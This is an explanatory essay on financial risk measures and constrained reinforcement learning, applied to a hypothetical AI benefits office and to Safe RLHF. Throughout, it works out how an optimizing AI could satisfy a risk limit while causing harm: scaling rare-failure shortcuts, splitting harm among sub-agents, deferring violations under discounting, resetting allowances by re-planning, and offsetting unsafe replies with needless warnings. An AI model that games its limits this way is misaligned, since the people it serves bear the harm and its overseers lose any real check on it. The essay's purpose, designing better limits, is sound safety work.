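Whether a particular limit fails depends on what the agent can choose from. If returns follow a normal distribution, a CVaR limit is hard to defeat. Armstrong and Brigo calculate that a ρ-arbitrage at the 1% level requires an expected return that exceeds the riskless rate by at least 2.665 standard deviations, which they consider unrealistic for investments of a year or less. Looser levels require less. Herdegen and Khan calculate that 2.5 standard deviations is enough to defeat a CVaR limit at any level above about 1.6%, which includes the 2.5% level in the Basel III bank rules.

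A *complete* market, in which every possible payoff is for sale at some price, is easier to exploit. Armstrong and Brigo show that it contains a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at level α exactly when insurance against some outcome costs at least 1/α times its expected payout, or 20 times at the 5% level. The trader's policy above meets this condition, because its premium of 1 is about 22 times the expected payout of 0.045. CVaR fails at every level in Black–Scholes, the best-known model of option prices, because the ratio of price to expected payout normally has no upper limit there.

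To find out whether this matters outside idealized models, Armstrong and Brigo examined options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, using actual buying and selling prices from five trading days in February 2014. The options expired that March. They used a computer to find the lowest level α at which a portfolio could cost nothing and have a negative CVaR. They tried two models for the probability of each value the index might reach. One extrapolated from past returns, and the other was a blend of two bell curves fitted to the option prices. They used the second model to test whether the loophole would remain when probabilities stayed close to market prices.

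With the blended model, such portfolios existed at levels below 0.01% on all five days. With the historical model, the lowest level ranged from less than 0.01% to 0.39%. Two runs of that model for 11 February, which differed only in their random simulations, gave 0.29% and less than 0.01%. Caps at 1% or 5% would have failed under either model, but Armstrong and Brigo stress that whether a cap works depends heavily on the risk manager's choice of probability model. A risk manager who assumed normal returns might conclude that a CVaR cap was safe, even if it would not restrain anyone under a model with more frequent extremes.

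### Moving harm into the tail

VaR caps can also make rare losses larger when the agent has ordinary risk aversion. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out what a risk-averse investor would do in a complete market if the probability of ending below a set level of wealth could not exceed α. The investor insures fully against moderately bad outcomes but leaves the worst ones, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Insurance costs most for those outcomes, and the cap doesn't limit the size of those losses. The investor pays for the extra insurance partly by accepting less wealth in the worst outcomes, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the cap.

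The office could do the same with its checking staff. Suppose a faulty batch of files occurs in 10% of years and a database failure in 4%, and never both in the same year. Without a limit, the AI divides the staff so that a faulty batch cuts off 60 people and a database failure 300. It then has to keep the chance of more than 50 cut-offs at or below 5%:

| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
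| Cut-offs from a faulty batch | 60 | 50 |
| Cut-offs from a database failure | 300 | 400 |
| Chance of more than 50 | 14% | 4% |
| Average per year | 18 | 21 |

The AI moves staff from the database to the batches. It now meets the cap, but both the average and the worst year are worse.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected losses instead, which makes losses smaller than they would be without any limit. They find that, in realistic settings, expected losses can be several times larger under a VaR cap than under their alternative. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem is smaller when prices can also jump suddenly, because the investor then moves towards insuring against every bad outcome.

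### Whether a right may be netted

In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) give two reasons against letting gains offset losses. First, the gain and the loss happen in different futures. If the office's shortcut goes wrong, the resident it would otherwise have helped has received nothing, so there is no gain to offset the eight cut-offs. Second, capital rules exist to protect a bank's creditors, who have no direct share in its surplus.

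Both reasons apply more strongly to rights. The resident who would have gained is usually not one of the eight who lose their payments. Netting therefore offsets losses in one possible future with gains in another, and also offsets some people's losses with someone else's gain, which Nozick rejected.

Some offsets are still reasonable. If the office wrongly stops a payment and restores it with interest two days later, the resident has lost less than if it had waited a month. The repayment reduces the harm because it reaches the same person in the same future. A resident may also accept a small risk for their own benefit, as patients do when they agree to surgery. For instance, the office might offer a move to a more generous scheme, with a slight chance of a gap in payments. But the resident has to make that choice, and an AI that assumed consent whenever the average was favourable would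 be netting again.

Limits on harm are harder to apply to acts that also prevent harm. Suppose the present filing system wrongly cuts off ten residents a year and a replacement would wrongly cut off two. A rule that counts the harm each act causes but not the harm it prevents might block the replacement. The office can avoid this by limiting the total harm under each policy, which is lower for the replacement, instead of the harm each change adds. Such a total would also favour deliberately cutting off one resident to save three others, but a limit on each person's risk would forbid that.

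Netting benefits against harms therefore seems defensible only within one person's outcome in one future, or with that person's agreement. In all other cases, the limit should count only harms.

### Penalties that grow faster than the harm

Removing credit for gains stops the shortcut from passing at any scale, but CVaR on harm alone still depends only on average harm when the probability of harm is below α. It is therefore the same for a harm of 8 with probability 0.5% and a harm of 800 with probability 0.005%. If the larger gamble brings more benefit, an optimizer can choose it without getting any closer to the limit.

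As a remedy, Armstrong and Brigo propose capping an expected penalty, where the penalty per unit of harm rises without bound as the harm grows. One example is harm raised to the power 1.5, with gains counted as zero. They prove that, under some technical conditions, any ρ-arbitrage with a chance of loss eventually breaks such a limit as the trader enlarges the position. In a market with a finite number of assets and proportional prices, the limit fails only if someone can make a free profit with no possible loss.

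The *entropic* charge is a common measure built on a steep penalty. With its parameter set to 1, it takes the average of *e* raised to the power of the harm *H*, and then takes the logarithm to return to the original units:

charge = ln E[*e*^*H*]

For the office's shortcut, with gains ignored, this is ln(0.995 + 0.005 × *e*^8) = 2.77. The table compares it with two larger and rarer harms:

| Harm | Probability | Average harm | CVaR at 5% | Entropic charge |
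|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.77 |
| 80 | 0.05% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 0.005% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 790 |

The entropic charge would block a large enough version of the shortcut even if gains could offset losses. With a cap of zero, for example, the shortcut would pass at half its original size but fail at full size. Herdegen and Khan named this property *sensitivity to large losses* in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* (2022). A measure has it if every position with some chance of loss becomes unacceptable once it is large enough. CVaR lacks the property when gains can offset losses, but Herdegen and colleagues show that CVaR has it for positions that can only lose.

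Designers who prefer to keep CVaR can cap it at many levels at once, with looser caps for rarer cases. Herdegen and Khan developed a measure of this type, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which they describe as no more complicated to compute than CVaR. For example, the office could keep its cap of zero on net CVaR at 5% and add a cap of 20 at 0.5%. The shortcut's CVaR at 0.5% is 8, so the AI could use it at up to 2.5 times its original size. Two caps would not be enough in general, because harms much rarer than 0.5% could still satisfy both.

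Steep penalties reward splitting a harm into parts that are charged separately. Suppose 100 sub-agents each take responsibility for one hundredth of the money that the eight residents would lose. Each part is then a harm of 0.08 with probability 0.5%, and all the parts occur together. The entropic charge on each part is about 0.0004, so the 100 charges add up to about 0.04 instead of 2.77, although the residents lose just as much. Finer splitting brings the sum down toward the average harm, so separate charging turns the steep penalty back into an expected-cost limit.

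If a charge more than doubles when the harm doubles, splitting the harm in half and charging each half separately lowers the total. Under a subadditive measure, splitting never lowers the total, so doubling the harm can never more than double the charge. Designers can't have both properties, so they have to apply a steep penalty to the combined harm.

A sum of entropic charges, unlike a sum of probabilities or CVaRs, can understate the combined risk, so adding up the separate charges in a shared budget isn't enough. The sum can also overstate the risk. In the lottery with 21 jobs, where exactly one job does harm, the separate charges add up to 1.65, but the charge on the whole plan is 1. The office could instead charge each part the amount by which it raises the charge on everything so far. The charge for the first hundredth of the shortcut's harm would then be 0.0004 and the charge for the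 last about 0.075, roughly 180 times as much. The total would be 2.77 however the AI divided the work. This calculation requires information about which parts can fail together.

The designers must also choose how steep the penalty is. In its general form, the entropic charge multiplies the harm by a parameter before taking the exponential, then divides the logarithm of the average by the same parameter. With the parameter at 0.1, the charge on the shortcut drops from 2.77 to 0.06, not far above the average harm. A steep penalty on total harm also treats eight cut-offs at once as worse than eight separate ones. This makes sense for an emergency fund that can run out, but a resident who is harmed alone still needs a personal limit.

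Armstrong and Brigo accept that steep penalties are harder on large institutions. They write that a larger institution should be able to manage risk better, and that its limits need to become stricter as it grows if they are to work in all market conditions, even though limits proportional to size seem fair. A developer who runs the same AI in 100 benefits offices would have little reason to object to a similar rule, since one fault could affect every office at once.

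### Which market assumptions matter for AI

The theorems assume that a trader can enlarge a position without limit, which Armstrong and Brigo call an idealization. The assumption is false for the office, which has 1,000 residents, so the AI can enlarge the shortcut at most 125 times (8 × 125 = 1,000). The limit on net harm still allows that largest version, which has a CVaR of −12.5 and a 0.5% chance of cutting off everybody. The finite number of residents therefore gives little protection, and the maximum harm is much higher for software that serves millions of people. An AI's gains may also shrink as it extends a shortcut to less suitable cases, much as a large trade moves prices against the trader. The AI might then stop short of the largest version because the benefits had run out, even though the limit would still allow more.

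The assumption of complete markets is even less realistic, since an AI cannot obtain every pattern of outcomes it might want. Armstrong and Brigo's original result and Basak and Shapiro's analysis both rely on it. The theorem about ρ-arbitrage does not, and the later test used S&P 500 options, which came from an incomplete market with trading costs. One suitable act is enough to defeat the cap if the agent can scale it up. Such acts are common outside finance. For example, skipping a backup or postponing maintenance saves a little almost every time but occasionally causes a disaster.

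Restricting the available acts can help. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) shows this for VaR and CVaR limits applied continuously. At each moment, the risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short period ahead, assuming the trader's investments stay the same. If the trader can hold only ordinary assets and the limit is strict enough relative to the assets' returns, it restrains the trader by capping the size of the position. But a trader with access to derivatives can keep renewing contracts that each carry a tiny chance of a huge loss, and still pass a CVaR check at every moment. An AI that can only approve or refuse payments resembles the first trader. One that can write its own software and redesign the office's procedures is closer to the second, because it can design acts whose rare failures the limit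 misses.

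## Setting the period: limits per step and over a whole course of action

Checks at each moment let the trader keep renewing risky contracts, but a yearly limit would apply to their combined risk. Designers who set such a limit must decide when the year begins, how the system may spread its risk allowance over the months, and what happens to any unused allowance at the end.

### Four limits on a run of decisions

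Researchers mostly study such limits in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which has these parts:

- a set of states, such as what the office knows about a resident's case
- a set of actions, such as continuing or stopping a payment
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
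- a reward for each action in each state, such as the help it delivers
- a cost for each action in each state, such as 1 for a wrongful cut-off and 0 otherwise
- a number of steps, *T*, and a limit on the costs

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that meet the limit.

In the usual version, the limit applies to the expected total cost, which has the same mathematical form as the reward and is therefore easy to handle. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions. Four kinds of limit matter most here. If *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, they are:

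| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[*c*₁ + … + *c*_T] ≤ *d* |
| Per-step cap | E[*c*ₜ] ≤ *p* at every step |
| Chance of any violation in the run | P(*c*₁ + … + *c*_T > 0) ≤ δ |
| Chance that the total exceeds a budget | P(*c*₁ + … + *c*_T > *d*) ≤ δ |

### What each limit guarantees

If the expected number of violations in a run is at most 0.01, then by the union bound the chance of any violation is at most 1%. The converse is false, because a run with a 1% chance of 100 violations and a 99% chance of none has an expected number of 1.

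The table shows four ways in which a run of 100 decisions could go. The first three have the same expected count:

| Plan | Highest risk at one step | Expected violations | Chance of any | Chance of more than ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risk at each step | 1% | 1 | 63% | almost 0 |
| One certain violation | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% chance that all 100 go wrong | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
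| Independent 0.01% risk at each step | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | almost 0 |

A limit of 1 on the expected count therefore permits a violation that is sure to happen, and also a small chance of a disaster. A 1% limit on the chance of any violation allows the last two plans and treats them as equal, because violations after the first don't count. An AI that had already wrongly cut off one resident would have no reason under this limit to avoid cutting off a second. A limit on the chance of exceeding ten violations allows the plan in the second row, which is sure to cause a violation.

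Some limits guarantee others. A cap of *p* at each of *T* steps keeps the expected total at or below *T* × *p*. If the chance of any violation is at most δ, so is the chance of exceeding any budget, since a run can't exceed a budget without at least one violation. If the expected total is at most δ × *d*, the chance that the total exceeds *d* is at most δ.

Wachi and colleagues report that the chance of any violation is hard to limit directly, so most research relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A common approximation limits the expected number of violations to δ. This also keeps the chance of any violation at or below δ, but it would rule out the plan in the third row.

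Damage can also vary widely between runs when only the expected total is limited. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a system repeatedly chooses whether to stop or to take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. With a hard budget of five units, the best policy takes the action five times and stops, so the damage is always five units. With a limit of five on the average, one optimal policy takes the action with probability 5/6 each time. One run in six then has no damage, but about 13% have more than ten units.

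### Dividing the risk in advance

A designer who wants to limit the chance of any violation over a whole run can divide that limit among the steps. By the union bound, the run meets the limit if every step stays within its share. Equal shares are the simplest choice. If a resident faces ten decisions a year and the annual limit is 1%, each decision may carry a risk of up to 0.1%.

Equal shares waste risk on steps that don't need it. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explain a method that Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published in 2008 to correct this:

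1. Divide the total risk equally among the steps.
2. Find the best plan that keeps every step within its share.
3. Calculate how much risk the plan actually takes at each step.
4. Where a step uses much less than its share, reduce the share part of the way towards the risk it uses.
5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps that used their full share.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the plan stops improving.

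Suppose nine of a resident's ten decisions are routine and carry a risk of only 0.02% each, while the tenth is a full review where allowing more risk would save a lot of time. If each round removes half of the unused share, the first round lowers each routine decision's share from 0.1% to 0.06%, which frees 0.36% in total and raises the review's share to 0.46%. The next two rounds raise the review's share to 0.64% and 0.73%, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.82%, while the total stays at 1%.

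Ayton and Levine's example is a racing car that may have at most a 0.1% chance of leaving the track. If the car's position follows a normal distribution, each share of risk determines a safety margin, and a smaller share requires a wider margin. If the standard deviation is 10 cm and the plan covers five points on the track, equal shares of 0.02% keep the planned path 35 cm from the edge at every point. Giving the corner 0.08% and each other point 0.005% lets the car pass 32 cm from the edge at the corner, where a tighter line saves time. Elsewhere the margin grows to 39 cm, which doesn't slow the car because it is in the middle of the road anyway.

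This reallocation is harmless when the same driver bears the risk at every point. If each share belonged to a different resident, reallocating could concentrate the risk on people who need an interpreter, as a shared budget can. The office should therefore reallocate risk only within one resident's allowance.

The shares also have to stay fixed while the plan runs. If a routine decision turns out to be safer than expected, the method as described can't transfer the unused part of its share to later decisions.

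### Letting the budget run down

The alternative is to keep a running balance. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget part of the state, so that the policy can act differently when little is left. The method works as follows:

1. At the start of a run, the balance *z* equals the full budget *d*.
2. After each action, the system subtracts the cost from the balance.
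3. The policy receives the balance along with everything else it observes.
4. If the balance falls below zero, the system receives a large penalty at every remaining step.

Costs can't be negative, so a balance that has gone below zero can't recover. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy approaches one that stays within the budget with probability 1, if such a policy exists.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and wheeled robots that had to avoid hazards. On the pendulum tasks, every test run stayed within the budget, whereas some runs exceeded it under standard methods that limit the average cost. The wheeled robots exceeded the budget in a few runs, but much less often than under the standard methods. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of runs also left a significant number over budget.

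The policy needs the remaining budget as an input. When Sootla and colleagues removed it from the state in the double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused and did the task far worse. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because such large values disturb training. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues tested it with only one budget at a time.

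In these tasks the budget limits harm that has already happened, such as time spent in a hazardous area. That would be too late to protect a right, because the balance wouldn't change until somebody had lost a payment. The office could instead estimate each decision's probability of a wrongful cut-off, given everything known at the time, and subtract it from the budget. If these probabilities can never add up to more than 1%, the expected number of violations is at most 0.01, and the chance of any violation is at most 1%. This holds only if the estimates are not too low.

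The balance left in a budget can also cap the next step. Wachi and colleagues prove that a run stays within its budget exactly when no step uses more than the balance at that moment. Caps fixed in advance can't replace this rule. With a 1% budget for two decisions, allowing one plan that uses it all on the first and another that uses it all on the second would require a 1% cap on each decision, which would also allow a plan that uses 2%.

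The balance alone would let the first decision use up everything. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides it by the number of steps left:

cap for this step = remaining budget / remaining steps

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action whose cost exceeds the cap. In the driving tasks Tomashevskiy used, the shield also lowers the cap when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

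Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the caps add up to no more than the budget, but they often add up to more. If no step uses any of the budget over ten steps, the caps add up to 2.9 times the budget, because each unused share raises the later caps. The total cost still stays within the budget, because each step can use only its share of what remains and the last step can use at most what is left.

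In simulations of merging, motorway driving, intersections and a racetrack, adding the shield to a driving policy reduced its average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. A shield with a fixed cap might have done as well, so the experiments don't show how much the budget contributed.

For the resident with nine routine decisions, the cap starts at 0.1% and rises to 0.15% by the fifth decision and 0.42% by the ninth. At the tenth it would be 0.82%, the figure that iterative risk allocation approaches. Iterative risk allocation gives the last decision this much risk only if that decision would benefit from it, whereas the rising cap allows it for whichever decision comes last. This gives an AI an incentive to delay closing a doubtful case until December.

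### Certifying a limit on the whole run

A running balance also makes it possible to calculate the chance that a policy will exceed its budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, a paper from September 2026, use this to limit the chance of an excessive total when nobody knows the true probabilities in advance. Their limit has the form

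P(*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + … > *d*) ≤ δ

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less.

The calculation needs a finite number of possible balances, so Lu and Yi round the budget and costs to whole multiples of a small unit η. They first set aside a small allowance for costs in the distant future, then round the remaining budget down and each cost up, so a run that passes the rounded test always passes the original one. In one experiment, the budget is 0.30, the allowance is 0.005 and the unit is 0.0015, so the balance starts at 196 units and the calculation covers 48 steps. A cost of 0.1 takes 67 units at the start and, with a discount factor of 0.85, 14 units ten steps later.

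The next part is a *Bellman recursion*, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, which starts at the last step and works backwards. Let *q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) be the chance that the policy will exceed its budget from state *s*, with balance *b*, at step *h*. At the end, *q* is 1 if the balance is below zero and 0 otherwise. Before that, it is the average over the possible next states *s*′:

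*q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *q*(*s*′, *b* − *w*, *h* + 1)

Here *a* is the action that the policy chooses and *w* is its rounded cost. Suppose the office may make at most one wrongful cut-off and has two decisions left, each with a 10% chance of causing one. If the first decision causes one, the chance of exceeding the budget is 10%; otherwise it is zero. Before the first decision, the chance is therefore 10% × 10% + 90% × 0, or 1%.

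The true probabilities are unknown, so the system takes *n* samples of what happens after each action in each state. It then works out a range of probabilities that fit the data and uses the least favourable ones at every stage of the recursion. If the samples in the office example are consistent with a risk of up to 15% per decision, the result is 2.25% instead of 1%. Lu and Yi call this cautious figure a certificate.

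One set of samples is enough to certify any number of policies. If the true probabilities lie within all the ranges, the certificate is at least as high as the true risk for every policy, including one the optimizer picked because it looked best on those same samples. Checking policies one by one would require extra data or a correction to give the same protection, because an optimizer that compares thousands of policies tends to find one whose risk looks lower in the samples than it really is.

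Lu and Yi also prove how many samples are enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

states × actions × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

The first term is the amount of data needed to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best in the comparison. The second is the amount needed to certify that the policy is safe, where ρ is the margin by which the comparison policies stay below the allowed risk. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with substantially less data.

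The second term is the problem for rights. If the allowed risk is 0.1%, the margin can't be larger than 0.1%, so 1/ρ² is at least a million. With a discount factor of 0.99, the term comes to about 100 million samples for each combination of state and action. A good simulator might supply that many, but the office makes only 10,000 decisions a year.

The theorems also assume that a planner can find the best certified policy once the data have been collected. Lu and Yi show that doing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their guarantee covers only policies that don't randomize, in problems where each action has a limited number of possible results.

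In the main experiment, each policy controls a battery in a simulated power network, a standard test case with 14 connection points. There are 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies. A policy is permitted only if the chance that the discounted severity of line overloads exceeds 0.30 is at most 15%. With 1,000 samples or fewer for each state and action, the method certified no policy in any of 60 trials. With 5,000, it chose the best permitted policy every time, with a return of 4.464.

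Lu and Yi compared this with a limit on the expected cost of 15% × 0.30 = 0.045, which guarantees the same chance constraint. That method produced no result with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with a million its average return was 4.455. The stricter limit reduced the return by only about 0.2%, so its main drawback in this network was that it needed more data. The reduction was much larger in a smaller artificial problem, where the average return with eight million samples was 4.40 under the chance constraint and 3.91 under the expected-cost limit.

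### Discounting later harm

The artificial problem also shows that discounting lets a system escape a limit if it can delay the cost for long enough. The problem's only costly state has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.50 and the discount factor is 0.95. A visit at step 13 counts as 0.51, which exceeds the budget, but a visit at step 14 counts as 0.49, and later visits count as even less. Runs in this problem are usually over by then.

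With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as only 0.7% of one at the start. An AI could make 152 violations at that point for the price of one now. The same thing happens to a running balance, because Sootla and colleagues' general formula divides it by the discount factor at every step. At 0.99, an untouched budget doubles in 69 steps and is 152 times its original size after 500. (Their experiments avoid this by setting the factor for safety costs to 1.)

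Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work through this problem in an appendix. The paper, from the California Institute of Technology in November 2026, trains a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. The aim is to keep the chance of any safety violation during an episode at or below δ. A cost of 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 for any other would express this directly, but Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall the learning, possibly because the signal arrives so rarely. They use a cost at each step instead. For an episode of *N* steps, the basic version is:

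- 1 − δ/*N* for a step in an unsafe state
- −δ/*N* for a step in a safe state

The constraint requires the expected total to be zero or less. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, so the chance of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. With discounting, the constraint guarantees only that this chance is at most δ × κ, where κ is the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on up to the last step.

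The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which worked better in practice. A humanoid episode lasts ten seconds, or 500 steps, and δ is 10%. At these settings κ is about 30, so the guarantee limits the chance of a violation only to about 300%, which rules out nothing. A policy could be certain to enter an unsafe state for one step in the last two seconds and still meet the basic version of the constraint, because that step would count as less than 0.018, while the credit for the safe steps would be nearly 0.02.

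The trained robots did much better than that. In the walking, squatting and crawling tasks, the method led to far fewer episodes with a violation than ordinary training for the same rewards. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. A penalty for unsafe states worked about as well in the squatting task, but only with the right weight, which they had no way to know beforehand. Their appendix also gives a repair, dividing δ by κ, which for the humanoid would mean training with a limit of about 0.33% instead of 10%.

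Discounting makes sense when a process may stop at any time. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates a discounted total to a run of random length that has the same chance of ending after each step. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance. If the office's AI had a 1% chance of shutting down after every decision, most of its distant violations would never happen. But it is meant to run all year, and a resident who loses a payment in December is no better off than one who loses it in January, so a budget over a fixed period doesn't need discounting.

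### Fresh starts and leftover allowances

Re-planning is one way an AI can get around a risk limit set over a fixed period. Many systems make a plan, carry out part of it, and plan again when they learn something new. If the limit is 1% and every new plan gets a fresh 1%, ten plans that each use their full allowance before the next one begins carry a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. An AI that can decide when to re-plan can also decide when to renew its allowance. Subtracting the risk it has already taken from each new plan's allowance prevents this. If the first plan has used 0.6% when the AI replaces it, the new plan gets 0.4%.

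An allowance of 1% per calendar year also resets, so the AI can expose a resident to a 1% risk on 31 December and another 1% on 1 January. Designers could instead let the allowance refill gradually, by 1/365 of the total each day up to a maximum of 1%. This prevents the double risk over two days, but the AI can still impose nearly 2% over a year by using the full 1% on the first day and then each day's refill as it arrives. To keep the total at 1% in any 12 months, the limit has to apply to a rolling window, in which each risk counts against the allowance for exactly a year after the act.

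Even a rolling window limits only the rate at which risk accumulates. A resident who depends on the office for 40 years, at a 1% risk each year, has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful cut-off. Deciding whether that is acceptable is the same kind of judgment as deciding how strict the annual limit should be, but designers who look only at a single year may make it without noticing.

An unused allowance also loses its value when the period ends. If the AI has 0.82% left at a resident's last decision of the year, it can take a gamble that it would have rejected in March, when saving the allowance for later might have been more useful. Letting the AI carry the remainder forward removes this deadline but allows the risk to accumulate, so that ten years of unused allowances would permit a single act with a 10% risk.

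A cap of 0.1% on each decision, alongside the annual budget, prevents both. The resident with nine routine decisions would then face a total risk of at most 0.28%, and the office would give up whatever the riskier review would have saved. A small penalty for risk in the AI's objective, like the one Bajgar and Horenovsky apply to plans below their threshold, would also give the AI a reason to leave some of its allowance unused.

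### Plans that a limit later rejects

Carrying an allowance forward also raises the question of whether the AI should still follow a January plan in June. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes the most basic requirement for long-run planning as *time consistency*, which means that decision-makers can count on their future selves to carry out their present intentions willingly. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) relates this to Bellman's principle that, whatever the first decision and the resulting state, the rest of an optimal plan must also be optimal from that state onwards.

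*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) sets out a matching condition for risk measures. Suppose two courses of action have identical costs until June, and in June the measure will rate the first at least as good as the second. A consistent measure must also rate the first at least as good in January.

CVaR fails this condition. Suppose the office's database fails in 5% of years, and the AI must plan in January how it would recover. Manual recovery would wrongly cut off 25 people for certain. Automatic recovery would be equally likely to cut off 40 people or nobody.

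| | Manual recovery | Automatic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5%, calculated in January | 25 | 20 |
| CVaR at 5%, calculated after the failure | 25 | 40 |

In January, the worst 5% of cases are exactly the years with a failure, so CVaR is the average harm in those years. Once the database has failed, the worst 5% are all cases in which automatic recovery goes wrong. A CVaR cap of 22 allows only automatic recovery when applied in January, but rules out both automatic and manual recovery when applied after the failure.

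There are two established ways to make CVaR consistent. *Precommitted* CVaR always judges a plan from the starting point. In the example, the AI would go ahead with automatic recovery, because only the January figure of 20 counts. *Nested* CVaR recalculates at every stage and includes the later results in the earlier ones. It gives automatic recovery a value of 40 after the failure, and therefore 40 in January too. The AI would then know from the start that neither method met the cap, and could make a better backup instead.

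Nested CVaR becomes extremely cautious over many stages. For example, a harm of 100 cut-offs might happen only if two independent systems fail, one after the other, each with a probability of 5%. The probability of the harm is then 0.25%. At the 5% level, ordinary CVaR is 5 cut-offs, while nested CVaR is 100, the same as if the harm were certain. If the harm required 12 such failures in successive months, its probability would be about one in 4 quadrillion, but nested CVaR would still be 100.

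A plan that meets other kinds of limit at the start can also break them later. Suppose a plan carries a 2% risk if the office gets busy, which has a 50% chance, and no risk otherwise. In January the overall risk is 1%, so the plan meets a 1% limit. If the office gets busy and applies the same limit again, the risk is 2% and the plan fails. Making the allowance part of the state fixes this. The January plan would assign an allowance of 2% to the busy case and nothing to the quiet one, and the AI would carry the relevant figure forward.

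A consistent plan can still be a bad way to protect a right, though. Suppose every resident has a 1% chance of a long hospital stay this year, and the AI plans to stop the payments of anyone who doesn't answer letters for a month. If only people in hospital fail to answer, and all of them are entitled to their money, each resident's risk in January of wrongly losing payments is 1%, which meets an annual limit of 1%. Precommitment would then require the AI to carry out the plan, even though by the time it stops a resident's payments, it is certain to be violating that resident's right.

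A per-step cap of the form Wachi and colleagues use for expected costs wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it averages over all the states a resident might be in at that step. The cap has to apply in each state separately, using what the office knows when it acts. With a 0.1% cap of that kind, the AI couldn't stop the payment of a resident it knew was in hospital, however unlikely the hospital stay had seemed in January. Nor could it get around the cap by not finding out where the resident was. If half of the people who stopped answering had moved away and lost their entitlement, stopping a payment because a letter went unanswered would still carry a 50% risk of stopping one the resident was entitled to.

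## Stopping safe behaviour from paying for unsafe behaviour

The plan for residents in hospital met its limit in January because the calculation averaged a certain violation with many harmless outcomes. Developers who train language models often average even more widely, over every prompt in the training data. Very safe replies to some prompts can then offset unsafe replies to others, an effect called *compensation*.

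### A price that follows the average

The method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) is the starting point for most later work. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions. If one reward model covers both helpfulness and harm, it has to blend the two. *Safe RLHF* therefore adds a separate *cost model*, which gives unsafe replies a positive score and safe replies a negative one. The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process with an expected-cost limit:

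maximize average reward subject to average cost ≤ 0

A *multiplier*, λ, sets the price of harm. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The language model trains to increase (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).
2. The system compares a moving average of recent costs with the cap. It raises λ if the average is above the cap and lowers λ if the average is below it.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the second step as:

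ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − cap)

With λ at 2 and a step size α of 0.1, an average cost 1 above the cap raises λ to 2.44, and an average 1 below the cap reduces it to 1.64. Designers therefore set the cap and training adjusts λ. This avoids the guesswork in fixed coefficients that Ramirez and colleagues criticized, but λ responds only to the average cost.

### What the average hides

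*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers two prompts, and the replies have harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the cap and λ falls, even though the second reply is unsafe.

Well over half of the replies can be unsafe. If every safe reply scores −10 and every unsafe one scores +5, two thirds can be unsafe before the average reaches zero. If the safe replies score −20, the share rises to four fifths. An optimizer can therefore offset unsafe replies by making safe ones even safer, for example by adding warnings to answers that were already harmless. Peng and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which some replies become too restrictive while others remain unsafe.

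They tested this on Alpaca-7B, an open language model, using prompts for which its average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 replies in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

RePO replaces each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0). In the example, the −10 becomes 0 and the +5 stays the same, so the average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. RePO requires this average to be zero, which is possible only if no reply is unsafe. During training, it optimizes all replies for helpfulness and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones.

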